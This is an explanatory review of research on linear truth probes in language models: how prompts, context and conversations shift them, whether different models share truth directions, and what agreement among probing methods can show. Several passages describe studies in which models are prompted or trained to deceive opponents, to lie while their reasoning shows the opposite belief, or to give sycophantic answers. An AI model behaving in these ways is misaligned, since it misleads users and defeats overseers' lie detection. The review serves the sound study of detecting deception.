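Poulis and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three simplest city tasks, the resulting probes were nearly orthogonal to those for bare statements. For counting and arithmetic, the two kinds of probe were more similar in the last layers.

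By contrast, differently worded questions gave highly similar probes. The usual noise in plain cosines would have lowered these similarities too, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the near-orthogonality.

When the prompt kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the probes closely matched those for bare statements, so the question alone isn't responsible for the change. Changing the colon to a full stop made hardly any difference. The word "Answer" matters more because it moves the last token from the end of the statement to the point where the model is about to give a verdict. The new direction may represent that verdict, while the old one may represent the model's processing of the statement as it reads.

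"Answer:" alone doesn't produce the full effect either. When it followed a statement introduced by a nonsense sentence, or by an instruction only to read the statement, the probes differed from those for bare statements, but less than they did with a question. The new direction doesn't seem tied to a particular word, since prompts that called for "True" or "False" gave probes similar to those from a prompt that called for "Yes" or "No".

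Retraining a probe for each prompt can exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Jayabahu used system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals about the secret bit, and trained probes only on exchanges with allies, where the model was supposed to be truthful. When he retrained the probe for each of 14 prompts, its AUROC on exchanges with rivals ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. A single probe trained on a fifteenth prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.00 on all 14.

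For one of these prompts, the retrained probe and the fixed probe were both 100% accurate on held-out exchanges with allies, but on exchanges with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.08 and the fixed probe 0.99. Many directions fit the training data, and the model and the exchanges were the same for both probes, so the difference came entirely from which direction each probe used.

Applying a fixed probe to both kinds of prompt is thus a useful check on the cosines, and Poulis and colleagues also did this. Probes trained on bare statements did much worse when the prompt included a question, at certain layers for plain and negated statements about cities and at most layers for the counting tasks. The drop was smaller for arithmetic probes. At least part of the change is therefore in the activations.

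Asking for a verdict also improved transfer between tasks. In the main model, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred poorly to the simple city tasks when the prompt had no question, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on them when it did. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from counting to the simpler city tasks. Transfer may have improved because different tasks share a representation of the verdict even where they don't share a representation of the statement's truth.

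### Premises and background text

Other text before a statement can also affect a probe. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put premises before proposed answers to school science questions. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere counts against the answer that its shortest day is in June.

Some probes were trained on answers without premises and others on answers with premises. The table shows the average probability of truth that the probes assigned, each at its most accurate layer of Llama-2-7B. Without a premise, the average was about 0.5. The last column gives the effect of replacing the premise with random letters, divided by the effect of the real premise.

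| Probe | Premises in training | Supported answers | Contradicted answers | Effect of random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | No | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Mass-mean | No | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| CCS | No | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| LR | Yes | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Mass-mean | Yes | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| CCS | Yes | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Among probes trained without premises, LR responded most to a relevant premise and CCS least. When the training data included premises, the methods differed much less. The weak result for CCS may be partly due to chance, because its accuracy on questions from this source depends heavily on the random initialization.

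For LR and CCS probes trained without premises, random letters had about as large an effect as relevant information, so not every shift should be read as a reassessment of the answer.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the premise itself in Llama-2-13B. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the probability that the probes gave to answers it supported and raised it for answers it contradicted, by up to about ten percentage points. LR directions had a smaller effect than mass-mean directions, even though all the shifts had the same length. Marks and Tegmark found a similar result with shifts of unequal length, so this is better evidence that the direction itself matters. However, the effect of each method's direction was measured with that method's own probe, not from the model's output.

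*How Context Shapes Truth* measured the angle between truth vectors with and without background text. For each statement, the study told the model to support or refute it, then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers. In the Llama and Mistral models, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15, but it never reached zero.

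In the final layer of the Llama model, text that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated the vectors by 13 to 22 degrees more than irrelevant text did. Background text also tended to lengthen the vectors. The largest average ratio of squared lengths was 1.34, or an increase in length of about 16%.

However, these angles don't depend on which statements are true, because swapping a statement's label reverses both of its vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged. The study therefore measured how context rotates the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, not how it rotates a truth direction shared by many statements.

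The angles may also overstate any change in a shared direction, because anything specific to one statement and its context widens them too.

### What counts as true in a conversation

A conversation can reverse how a probe classifies answers to some questions while barely affecting others. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this with LR probes in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained the probes on correct and incorrect answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

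The first probe reversed when the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation gave examples of wrong answers. This suggested that the probe tracked the expected answer, so the researchers trained a new one on data that also included opposite-day examples with factual labels. They then replayed a conversation in which the model appeared to endorse the spiritual power of chakras. The new probe still separated correct from incorrect answers to general questions, but reversed on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%.

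A change of coordinates that applied to all activations is unlikely to explain the reversal, because it would have affected the general questions too. Unfinished computation is also an unlikely explanation, because the reversal persisted through the later layers.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation changes with the role the model is playing. When two simulated copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's output switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute, but the chakra conversation shows a similar reversal on questions with clearer answers.

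CCS was even less reliable. Many of the runs that classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly without a conversation did worse than chance on general questions after a conversation.

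## Do different models have the same truth direction?

Separately trained models represent truth in similar ways, but the evidence that they share one truth direction is indirect. Their activations use unrelated coordinates, so researchers can't measure the angle between one model's truth direction and another's. Instead, they look for the same pattern in each model, compare the angles between several directions within each model, or train a map from one model's activations to the other's.

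### What a change of coordinates does

Suppose one model has the activation h for a statement and another has Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. The second model then holds exactly the same information. The difference between the class means changes from Δ to AΔ, but a probe has to change in another way. To give every statement the same score as before, the new probe w′ must satisfy w′ · (Ah) = w · h, so

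w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

For example, let A triple the second coordinate and leave the first alone.

| | First model | Cosine | Second model | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mean differences | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 |
| Two probes | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3) | 0.8 |

Directions that are perpendicular in one model can therefore be far from perpendicular in the other, even though the models encode the same things. A preserves all angles only if it is a rotation or reflection, with or without a uniform change of scale. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores, and any invertible A leaves it unchanged because the scores stay the same. If the two coordinates in the first model are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the Mahalanobis cosine in that model is 0. In the second model the variances are 1 and 9, and the numerator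 is 1 × 1 − 9 × (1/3) × (1/3) = 0, so the cosine is also 0.

The coordinates also affect some probing methods. Whitened mass-mean finds matching probes in both models, because the within-class covariance becomes AΣAᵀ and

(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹AΔ = (A⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

Plain mass-mean probing can give different results for two models that represent the same information in different coordinates. Suppose an activation is (h₁, h₂) in the first model and (h₁, 3h₂) in the second. If Δ, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, is (1, 1) in the first model, it is (1, 3) in the second. The first probe's score is then h₁ + h₂ and the second's is h₁ + 9h₂, so the two can disagree on many statements. Logistic regression has the same weakness when it penalises the length of its weight vector w, since that length depends on the coordinates.

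Researchers can compare two models' probes without a map between the models' activation spaces by running the same statements through both models and correlating the probes' scores. They should do this separately for true and false statements, since any two accurate probes will correlate across the whole dataset simply because both track the labels.

### When theory guarantees a linear match

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain assumptions, if two models make identical predictions, their final activations differ only by a linear map. The result covers models in which the probability of a next token y after a text x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector for the token. Replacing f with Af and g with (A⁻¹)ᵀg, where A is an invertible matrix, changes none of the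 dot products, so the predictions stay the same.

The proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens y and z is f(x) · (g(y) − g(z)). If two models assign the same probabilities, they agree on all of these numbers. For activations with d coordinates, choose d pairs of tokens whose differences g(y) − g(z) are linearly independent in each model. Put these differences into the columns of a matrix G for the first model and G′ for the second. Then Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x) for every text, and therefore

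f′(x) = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀf(x).

The matrix multiplying f(x) doesn't depend on the text, so it is the linear map between the models. Every linear probe on one model's final activations, including a truth probe, would have an exact counterpart in the other.

The argument requires the two models to have final activations of the same size, enough variety among their token vectors, and identical probabilities for every continuation of every text. Nearly identical probabilities aren't enough, because the argument relies on logarithms of probability ratios. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference hardly affects how well they predict text, but it changes the log-ratio by 6.9.

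The theorem also applies only to the final activation, while truth probes usually work best in the middle layers. Two networks could reach the same final activation through different intermediate steps. Roeder and colleagues' result makes a linear match between models plausible, but it doesn't guarantee one in the middle layers.

### The same pattern in many models

Researchers can check whether different models share an internal pattern without mapping one model's activations onto another's. For example, Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

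Vicidomini looked for common patterns in 14 small models from six families. On CounterFact, the axis he fitted in each model separated true from false statements with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.88. The axis worked best at a layer between 36% and 63% of the way through the network. At that layer, in all 14 models, the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, separated true from false better than the output of the feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own.

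Vicidomini also found a pattern in 13 of the 14 models that depended on how he measured it. The feed-forward network moved true statements towards the "true" end of the axis at the best layer, where he had fitted the axis, and towards the "false" end one layer later. When he fitted the axis at other layers, the reversal usually moved too, so that it again came one layer after the fit. A layer's output includes what its feed-forward network has just added, so an axis fitted to that output partly points towards the addition. When he left the addition out of the fit, the feed-forward network mostly moved true statements towards the "false" end at the fitted layer as well. Different models can therefore show the same pattern because they were measured the same way.

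His interventions are more convincing. When he switched off the feed-forward networks in the three layers after the best layer and refitted the axis, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models he tested. Switching off attention instead lowered it in eight of the nine. The models therefore seem to process truth in similar ways, although this doesn't show that their truth directions correspond.

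Vicidomini recorded several predictions before running his experiments, and four of them failed. Three were about these mechanisms:

- He expected Phi-2, in which attention and the feed-forward network work in parallel, not to show the opposition between them. It did.
- He expected two Granite models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, to behave like the others. Their feed-forward networks deviated.
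- He expected the opposing effects of attention and the feed-forward network after the best layer to follow model size. They didn't once he had measured ten models.

The fourth prediction was about why models resemble each other, and it relies on a different kind of comparison.

### Comparing angles instead of directions

Vicidomini compared models using CounterFact, which groups its facts by relation, such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or a place's continent. For each of 33 relations, he fitted a separate axis to 60 pairs of true and false statements. He then calculated the cosines between all 528 pairs of axes in each model. Comparing these cosines across models is like checking whether two maps show the same cities by comparing the distances between the cities, which works even if one map is upside down.

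The tables of cosines can be compared across models, although the axes can't, because each entry, such as the one for "mother tongue" and "official language", refers to the same two relations in every table. He correlated the tables entry by entry and tested each correlation by shuffling the relation labels.

Sampling noise in the tables lowers the correlations. To correct for it, he rebuilt each model's table from four samples of statements and took the average correlation between the rebuilt tables as the table's reliability. If two models' tables have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, noise limits their expected correlation to √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.68 is then corrected to 0.68/0.85 = 0.80.

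All 91 pairs of models had positive correlations. After correction for unreliability, the correlations averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.488 to 0.983, and all but one were statistically significant. The average reliability was about 0.87, so the uncorrected average must have been about 0.7.

The cosine tables are more alike than a linear match between the models requires. An arbitrary linear map would change the cosines, so the similarity suggests that the maps between these models preserve angles fairly well, at least among the axes tested. Dissimilar tables would have been harder to interpret, because different coordinates alone could have produced them.

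The agreement holds only for facts that both models know. Vicidomini left out relations on which the axis had an AUROC below 0.6 in either model. This exclusion is reasonable because an axis for unknown facts is mostly noise. For OLMo-2-1B, it raised the reliability from 0.586 to 0.905 but left only 13 of the 33 relations.

A bigger problem is that the shared arrangement may partly reflect subject matter. Each axis is the strongest contrast between the two members of the pairs, regardless of which member is true. The pairs for mother tongue, languages spoken and official language all contrast one language with another. If the activation at the full stop partly encodes words such as "French" and "English", these three axes could be similar in any model that represents languages, even if it doesn't represent truth consistently.

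Vicidomini tested whether the wording alone could explain the agreement. The correlations between models averaged only 0.027 in an early layer, so the arrangement develops later. But the meaning of earlier words could also reach the full stop in those later layers. He adds that the axes of all relations are identical in the embeddings, before the first layer. This result is uninformative because every statement ends in the same full stop. The two members of a pair therefore have the same embedding there, and their difference is zero, so it defines no axis.

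Another result supports comparing arrangements rather than single directions. When Vicidomini removed the full stop from the statements, the overall truth axis had a cosine of only 0.474 with the original, but the tables of cosines had a correlation of 0.775.

### Family resemblance

Models from the same family agreed somewhat more (average corrected correlation 0.861) than models from different families (0.786). Vicidomini estimates that the difference is 3.8 times its standard error, but this overstates the evidence because each model appears in 13 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Ten of the 15 same-family pairs are pairs of Qwen models, and three of those models are versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the difference may reflect similarity among Qwen models more than similarity within families in general.

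His fourth failed prediction was that models agree because of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The Llama and Gemma models in the study were distilled, while TinyLlama and OLMo-2-1B were not. Yet TinyLlama ranked fifth and OLMo seventh in average agreement with the other models, ahead of all the Llama and Gemma models. Distillation is therefore not necessary for the agreement. Other shared influences remain possible, such as overlap in the models' training text.

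### Carrying a probe from one model to another

A more direct test is to learn a map from one model's activations to another's. If the map is accurate, a probe trained on the second model should also work on the first model's mapped activations.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained such maps between seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 42 ordered pairs. Their method, MATCHA, works in three steps:

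1. For each layer of the target model, take a weighted average of the source model's layers. The weights depend on the input.
2. Multiply the result by a matrix that is the same for all layers.
3. Add a correction from a small neural network.

They trained the maps on about 1,000 general instructions without truth labels, so the maps couldn't learn to predict correctness directly. They then took a probe trained on the target model's activations to predict whether an answer to a TriviaQA question is correct, and applied it to translated activations from the source model. The table compares MATCHA's AUROC with that of five baselines.

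| Method | How it matches layers | Same number of layers | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | Learned, varies with the input | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | Same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Terminal | Counting back from the last layer | 0.647 | 0.634 | not applicable |
| HOT | Optimal transport, a way of matching two sets at the lowest total cost | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
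| Command-V | Same relative depth, with a separate linear regression for each pair of layers | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| CKA | Weighted by a measure of similarity between layers | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |

MATCHA does best in every column, though its lead over relative depth is only 0.004 when the source model is deeper. All the results are above chance, so some of what the probe uses carries over between models, but an AUROC below 0.7 is weak. The comparison doesn't include the probe's AUROC on its own model's activations, so it doesn't show how much of this weakness comes from the transfer.

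The maps capture the activations in general much better than these figures suggest. For 81% to 85% of held-out prompts, the translated activation was closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. The training objective may explain the contrast, because it minimises the squared error over all coordinates and so favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. If only 1% of the variance lies along a truth direction, a map can reproduce the other 99% and lose the truth direction completely.

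The small training set could also explain poor transfer. The source activations have between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions, so even a linear map has more weights per output than there were training prompts. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models represent truth differently.

Some results are compatible with a roughly linear relationship between models. When Sudakov and colleagues compared MATCHA with simplified versions, the full method had the highest AUROC on 9 of the 42 pairs, and a version without the small neural network had the highest on 11. This nonlinear correction seems to add little for this probe, even though it helps reproduce the activations.

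A successful transfer wouldn't prove that the models share a truth direction either. Like other probes for the correctness of a model's own answers, this one may partly detect how hard the question is. Obscure questions tend to be hard for every model, so a probe that detects difficulty could transfer between models even if they encode the truth of statements differently. Transferring a probe trained on simple true and false statements would be a better test.

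### Base and chat versions

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. The two are easier to compare than unrelated models because the chat model starts from the base model's weights. A truth direction can still work after this kind of training, although the relations between directions can change. For example, the direction from *Social Priors* worked unchanged on 15 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model.

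Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three Llama models. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own earlier answer to agree with a user. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the chat version for the 70-billion-parameter model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also transferred better to the four types of truth in the base versions than in the chat versions.

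Each probe was tested only on the model it was trained on, so unmatched coordinates can't explain the drop. A different choice of layer can't explain it either, because the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions. However, the effect in the Qwen models depended on the penalty on the probe's weights.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the weaker transfer reflects a change in geometry that could explain why chat models are more sycophantic. This is speculative, because they didn't test whether changing the geometry changes the behaviour. The drop may also have occurred because the probe became worse at recognising correct answers in a chat, whether or not those answers are sycophantic. The model's original answer is more likely to be correct than the one it switches to, so a factual probe can do better than chance on this test just by recognising correct answers. Testing the probe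 on ordinary multiple-choice answers in both versions would help separate the two explanations.

In Vicidomini's comparison, the effect of instruction tuning varied between models. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same arrangement of relations, with a corrected correlation of 0.983, the highest of all 91 pairs. The two versions of Gemma-2-2B had a correlation of 0.882. The tuned Gemma agreed least with the other models, with an average of 0.670, compared with 0.779 for its base version. But its single truth axis separated true from false better than the base version's, with an AUROC of 0.876 compared with 0.777.

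### Training the same model twice

Released models differ in training data, size, architecture and tokenizer all at once. The cleanest comparison would be to train one architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the truth probes. None of these cross-model studies does this. The seeds in Vicidomini's work only determine which statements go into a sample.

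His closest substitute is the comparison of TinyLlama-1.1B with Llama-3.2-1B, which have similar architectures and sizes. A full linear probe had an AUROC of 0.831 on both. But the models differ in training data and number of layers (22 and 16), and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.022, so the match to three decimal places is a coincidence. Even equal AUROCs don't show that the directions correspond.

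Without a comparison across seeds, it is hard to judge whether a correlation of 0.8 between two models is high or low. The correction for reliability accounts for the choice of statements but not for randomness in training. If two training runs that differed only in seed also had a correlation of about 0.8, differences in data and architecture would hardly matter, whereas a correlation of 0.99 would mean that those differences matter a good deal.

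### A possible common cause

Models might develop similar truth directions because tracking truth helps them predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that this helps because false statements tend to occur near each other, so one false statement makes another more likely to follow.

A simple example shows how much a model can gain by tracking truth. Suppose 90% of texts come from a reliable source that always gives the right answer, and 10% come from an unreliable one that picks at random from 100 possible answers. Each text contains two facts. A model that doesn't use the truth of the first fact gives any particular wrong answer to the second a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A false first fact means the source is unreliable, so a model that uses this information raises the probability to 0.01. If the second answer is also wrong, the model's loss on it falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

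The benefit of tracking truth depends on the training text, not the architecture, so it would apply to models from every family. It would disappear if falsehoods were scattered at random, because the truth of one statement would then not help predict the truth of the next. Training small models on texts that differ in how clustered the falsehoods are could test whether more clustering produces a stronger truth direction.

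But two models could both track reliability, because training rewards it, and still represent mother tongues, manufacturers and continents with different geometries. Ying and colleagues point out that the theory makes simplifying assumptions and leaves open whether the resulting truth code generalises across many relations. Because "true" here only means common in the training data, models trained on similar data could all place a widespread misconception on the "true" side of their truth directions.

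## What can agreement among methods show, and what can it not show?

Agreement among methods can show that a direction isn't an accident of one method or one random start, but not that it represents truth, because the methods may all have found another property that correlates with truth in the data. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since two methods can return very different vectors for the same feature.

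### The argument from agreement

LR, mass-mean probing and CCS would be unlikely to find matching directions if each direction reflected only the quirks of its method. So if the directions do match, the shared direction is probably a real feature of the model. Scientists reason the same way when several instruments give the same reading.

Agreement among methods is stronger evidence when their errors are unrelated, but probing methods share most of their inputs. They usually use the same activations for the same statements. LR and mass-mean probes also share truth labels, while CCS and the top component of pair differences share contrast pairs. If every true statement in the training set is also widely believed, every method gets the same misleading data.

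*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) compared CCS with the top component, which does not use consistency. In every case tested, the two gave the same answer more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This excess agreement means they make some of the same mistakes, which is evidence of a shared source of error. That source could be the model itself, because a perfect readout of its knowledge would repeat its factual mistakes.

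### What agreement does to the odds

Suppose a direction is equally likely to track truth or a correlate of truth, such as common belief, and that methods agree with probability 0.9 in either case. Finding agreement then leaves the odds that the direction tracks truth rather than the correlate unchanged, because it multiplies them by 0.9/0.9 = 1. Passing a test would multiply those odds by nine if directions that track truth pass it with probability 0.9 and directions that track the correlate pass it with probability 0.1.

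Agreement does provide evidence against a third possibility, that the direction is an artefact of one method. In this made-up example, methods agree on an artefact with probability 0.05, and an artefact passes the test with probability 0.5.

| Explanation | At the start | After agreement | After agreement and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 33.3% | 48.6% | 87.6% |
| A correlate of truth | 33.3% | 48.6% | 9.7% |
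| An artefact of the method | 33.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

More tests help only if a direction for a correlate of truth would be likely to fail them. For example, a direction that tracks whether a statement is commonly believed would pass any number of tests made up of uncontroversial facts.

### Why a low CCS loss doesn't single out truth

CCS was supposed to avoid this problem. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth are consistent across negation, so a search for consistency should find truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't support this argument.

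Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Let z be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p⁺ = z and p⁻ = 1 − z. Its loss on every question is

(z + (1 − z) − 1)² + min(z, 1 − z)² = 0.

This probe answers "Yes" to "Are zebras mammals?" and "No" to "Are cats mammals?", yet no probe can have a lower loss.

Their other theorem shows that any probe can be turned into one with the same loss and any desired set of answers. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ changes the answer to a question. The consistency term stays the same, because the quantity it squares only changes sign. The original confidence term can change, because it favours probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so the proof uses a version that favours both equally.

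The theorems don't show that CCS will find such a probe, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A CCS probe has to compute its probabilities from activations, and a linear one may be unable to detect the letter z. This limit rules out little on a small training set, where a linear probe can fit almost any mixture of answers, but most such fits would fail on new questions. The theorems therefore show that a probe with low loss need not track truth. Which property CCS finds depends on the model, the prompts and the optimiser.

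### Planted distractions

Farquhar and colleagues planted other properties in the prompts to see what the methods find in practice. They tested CCS, the top component and k-means clustering, which sorts the pair differences into two groups. They used 50 random seeds for each method and ran the tests on Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and an instruction-tuned version of T5.

In one experiment, both prompts in each pair about a film review ended in the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In Chinchilla, the top component and k-means separated the prompts by this word and were no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. CCS identified the word with 100% accuracy on many seeds but not on others. The word's direct effect should cancel in the difference between the two prompts, so the methods were probably detecting how the word changes the model's representation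 of "positive" and "negative".

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion and not the sentiment of the review. This is a direct counterexample to the argument from agreement, because methods with different rules converged on the same wrong property. The review's sentiment was still visible as smaller groups in plots of the activations. (LR with truth labels also did well, but the reported figure is its accuracy on training data, which is a weak test in so many dimensions.)

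In the last version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text, but it explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. The top component and k-means mostly predicted the correct answer.

One reply is that these prompts are artificial. Without the planted text, the methods classified film reviews accurately. The instruction-tuned T5 was also harder to distract, and showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion five times. The experiments show that truth isn't always the most prominent contrast, but they don't show that it rarely is.

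Burns had also replied in 2022 that if a model has only a few truth-like features, researchers can list them all and then work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. However, their experiments don't establish that models have features for these sets of beliefs. As they point out, the probe in the film-review experiment might only detect whether the prompt's two uses of "positive" or "negative" match.

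### Properties that coincide with truth

Labels would solve the problem of Alice's opinion but create another. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers can label only statements they are sure are true or false. The true ones also tend to be easy to verify, acceptable to say, present in textbooks and widely believed, so a probe for any of these properties would do well on the usual training and test sets. To remove every such overlap, researchers would need statements that nobody can label with confidence.

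They argue that consistency can't isolate truth either. For any claim A, the probabilities of A and not-A sum to one, and A could be "this sentence is true and commonly believed". This argument needs a correction, because CCS doesn't compare a claim with its logical opposite. It applies the same probe to a sentence and to the negated sentence. A common misconception shows the difference:

| Property | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are not blind" | Sum |
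|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commonly believed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

CCS would penalise the last two properties on this pair. Their objection still holds for common belief itself, which is as consistent as truth wherever most people have an opinion. Without misconceptions in the data, CCS can't distinguish any of the four properties from one another.

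Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on simple statements and their negations in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. Centring the plain and negated sentences separately should prevent this in a linear probe, but these figures come from a small neural network, which can detect differences that centring doesn't remove. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results from other set-ups, so the choice of probe may not fully explain the result.

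Common misconceptions are a natural way to test whether a method finds truth or common belief. When Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA for this, the unsupervised methods did poorly in Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths. This difference would be surprising if the methods simply read out knowledge stored in the model, though the instruction may also change what the model computes. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes, which were trained on labelled data, probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact.

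In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 characters, including Darwin. They used a probe to score false statements that the character would have accepted in their time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training the model to speak in character raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05. The probe therefore doesn't simply track what the current character believes.

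Sturgeon and colleagues also found a cosine of −0.003 between the truth direction and a direction separating falsehoods the character would accept from those it would reject. The small change in scores is better evidence than this cosine, since plain cosines often hide similarity. Neither result separates truth from present-day belief, because hardly anyone believes in the aether now.

Their work also suggests that the probes follow the model's state more than the facts. They trained another version of the model on narrow harmful data, which makes a model broadly malicious. False statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities then scored 0.28 higher on the same scale, although the facts had not changed. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), probes trained on true and false statements predicted when a model would retract its own answer, which also suggests that they capture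 what the model treats as true. This is arguably more useful than factual truth for detecting lies, but its reliability for checking facts is limited by the model's knowledge.

### Truth or the expected answer

In ordinary training data, the correct answer is usually also the answer the model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions "Bob". When checking addition, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

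They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the expected answer are the same, and tested them on prompts with Bob. The table gives the share of a performance gap that each method recovered, where 0 matches a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 1 matches a truth probe tested on Alice's prompts. In the harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

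| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| LR | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Mass-mean | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Whitened mass-mean | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| LR on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Mass-mean on contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Top component of pair differences | 0.66 | 0.54 |

All seven methods favour the correct answer over the expected one. This is much stronger evidence than their agreement on Alice's prompts, where both explanations predict success. In the harder test, retraining all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones lowered the average only from 0.56 to 0.53.

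The result depends on the layer. The researchers chose the earliest layer at which a probe nearly reached its best performance on its training distribution, usually in the middle of the network. In later layers, labelled probes sometimes followed the model's output. CCS and the top component rarely did. Their accuracy on Alice's prompts predicted their accuracy on Bob's well, but they were less accurate overall.

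CCS did far worse when it was trained on all the data, as an unsupervised method is meant to be. Its score on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.54 to 0.15, and the top component's score fell from 0.54 to 0.36. This is probably because the mixed data contain other strong contrasts, as in the experiments with the fictional Alice's opinions. So CCS benefited from training data in which people had already made sure that the model was truthful.

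Only Bob makes these mistakes, so the experiment can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what most people would say. Both would classify his incorrect sums as false.

Jayabahu examines a case where the training data can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. In his secret-bit game, the labels for "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical on exchanges with allies, so any method trained on those labels returns the same direction for both. On exchanges with rivals the labels are opposites, so the direction's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

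He trained a Gemma-2-9B model with three seeds, rewarding it for deceiving rivals. Probes trained on exchanges with allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on exchanges with rivals at the final layer, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The three runs agreed almost perfectly on a direction that ranked the true bits backwards. When he added exchanges with rivals to the probes' training data, labelled with the true bit, the AUROC rose to 1.000 in all three runs. The new probes had about twice as many training examples, but adding more exchanges with allies would not have separated truth from the prescribed answer, because the two have identical labels in those exchanges. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it.

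Other kinds of training may hide a model's beliefs better than Mallen and colleagues' fine-tuning did. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they told the user. Two activation probes did much worse on these models than on models that were only instructed to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this partly reflects how Cooney verified the beliefs.

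### Why disagreement is weak evidence too

Methods that read the same feature often produce a low cosine between their directions, because of covariance, noise and redundancy. A low cosine is therefore not good evidence that two methods read separate features.

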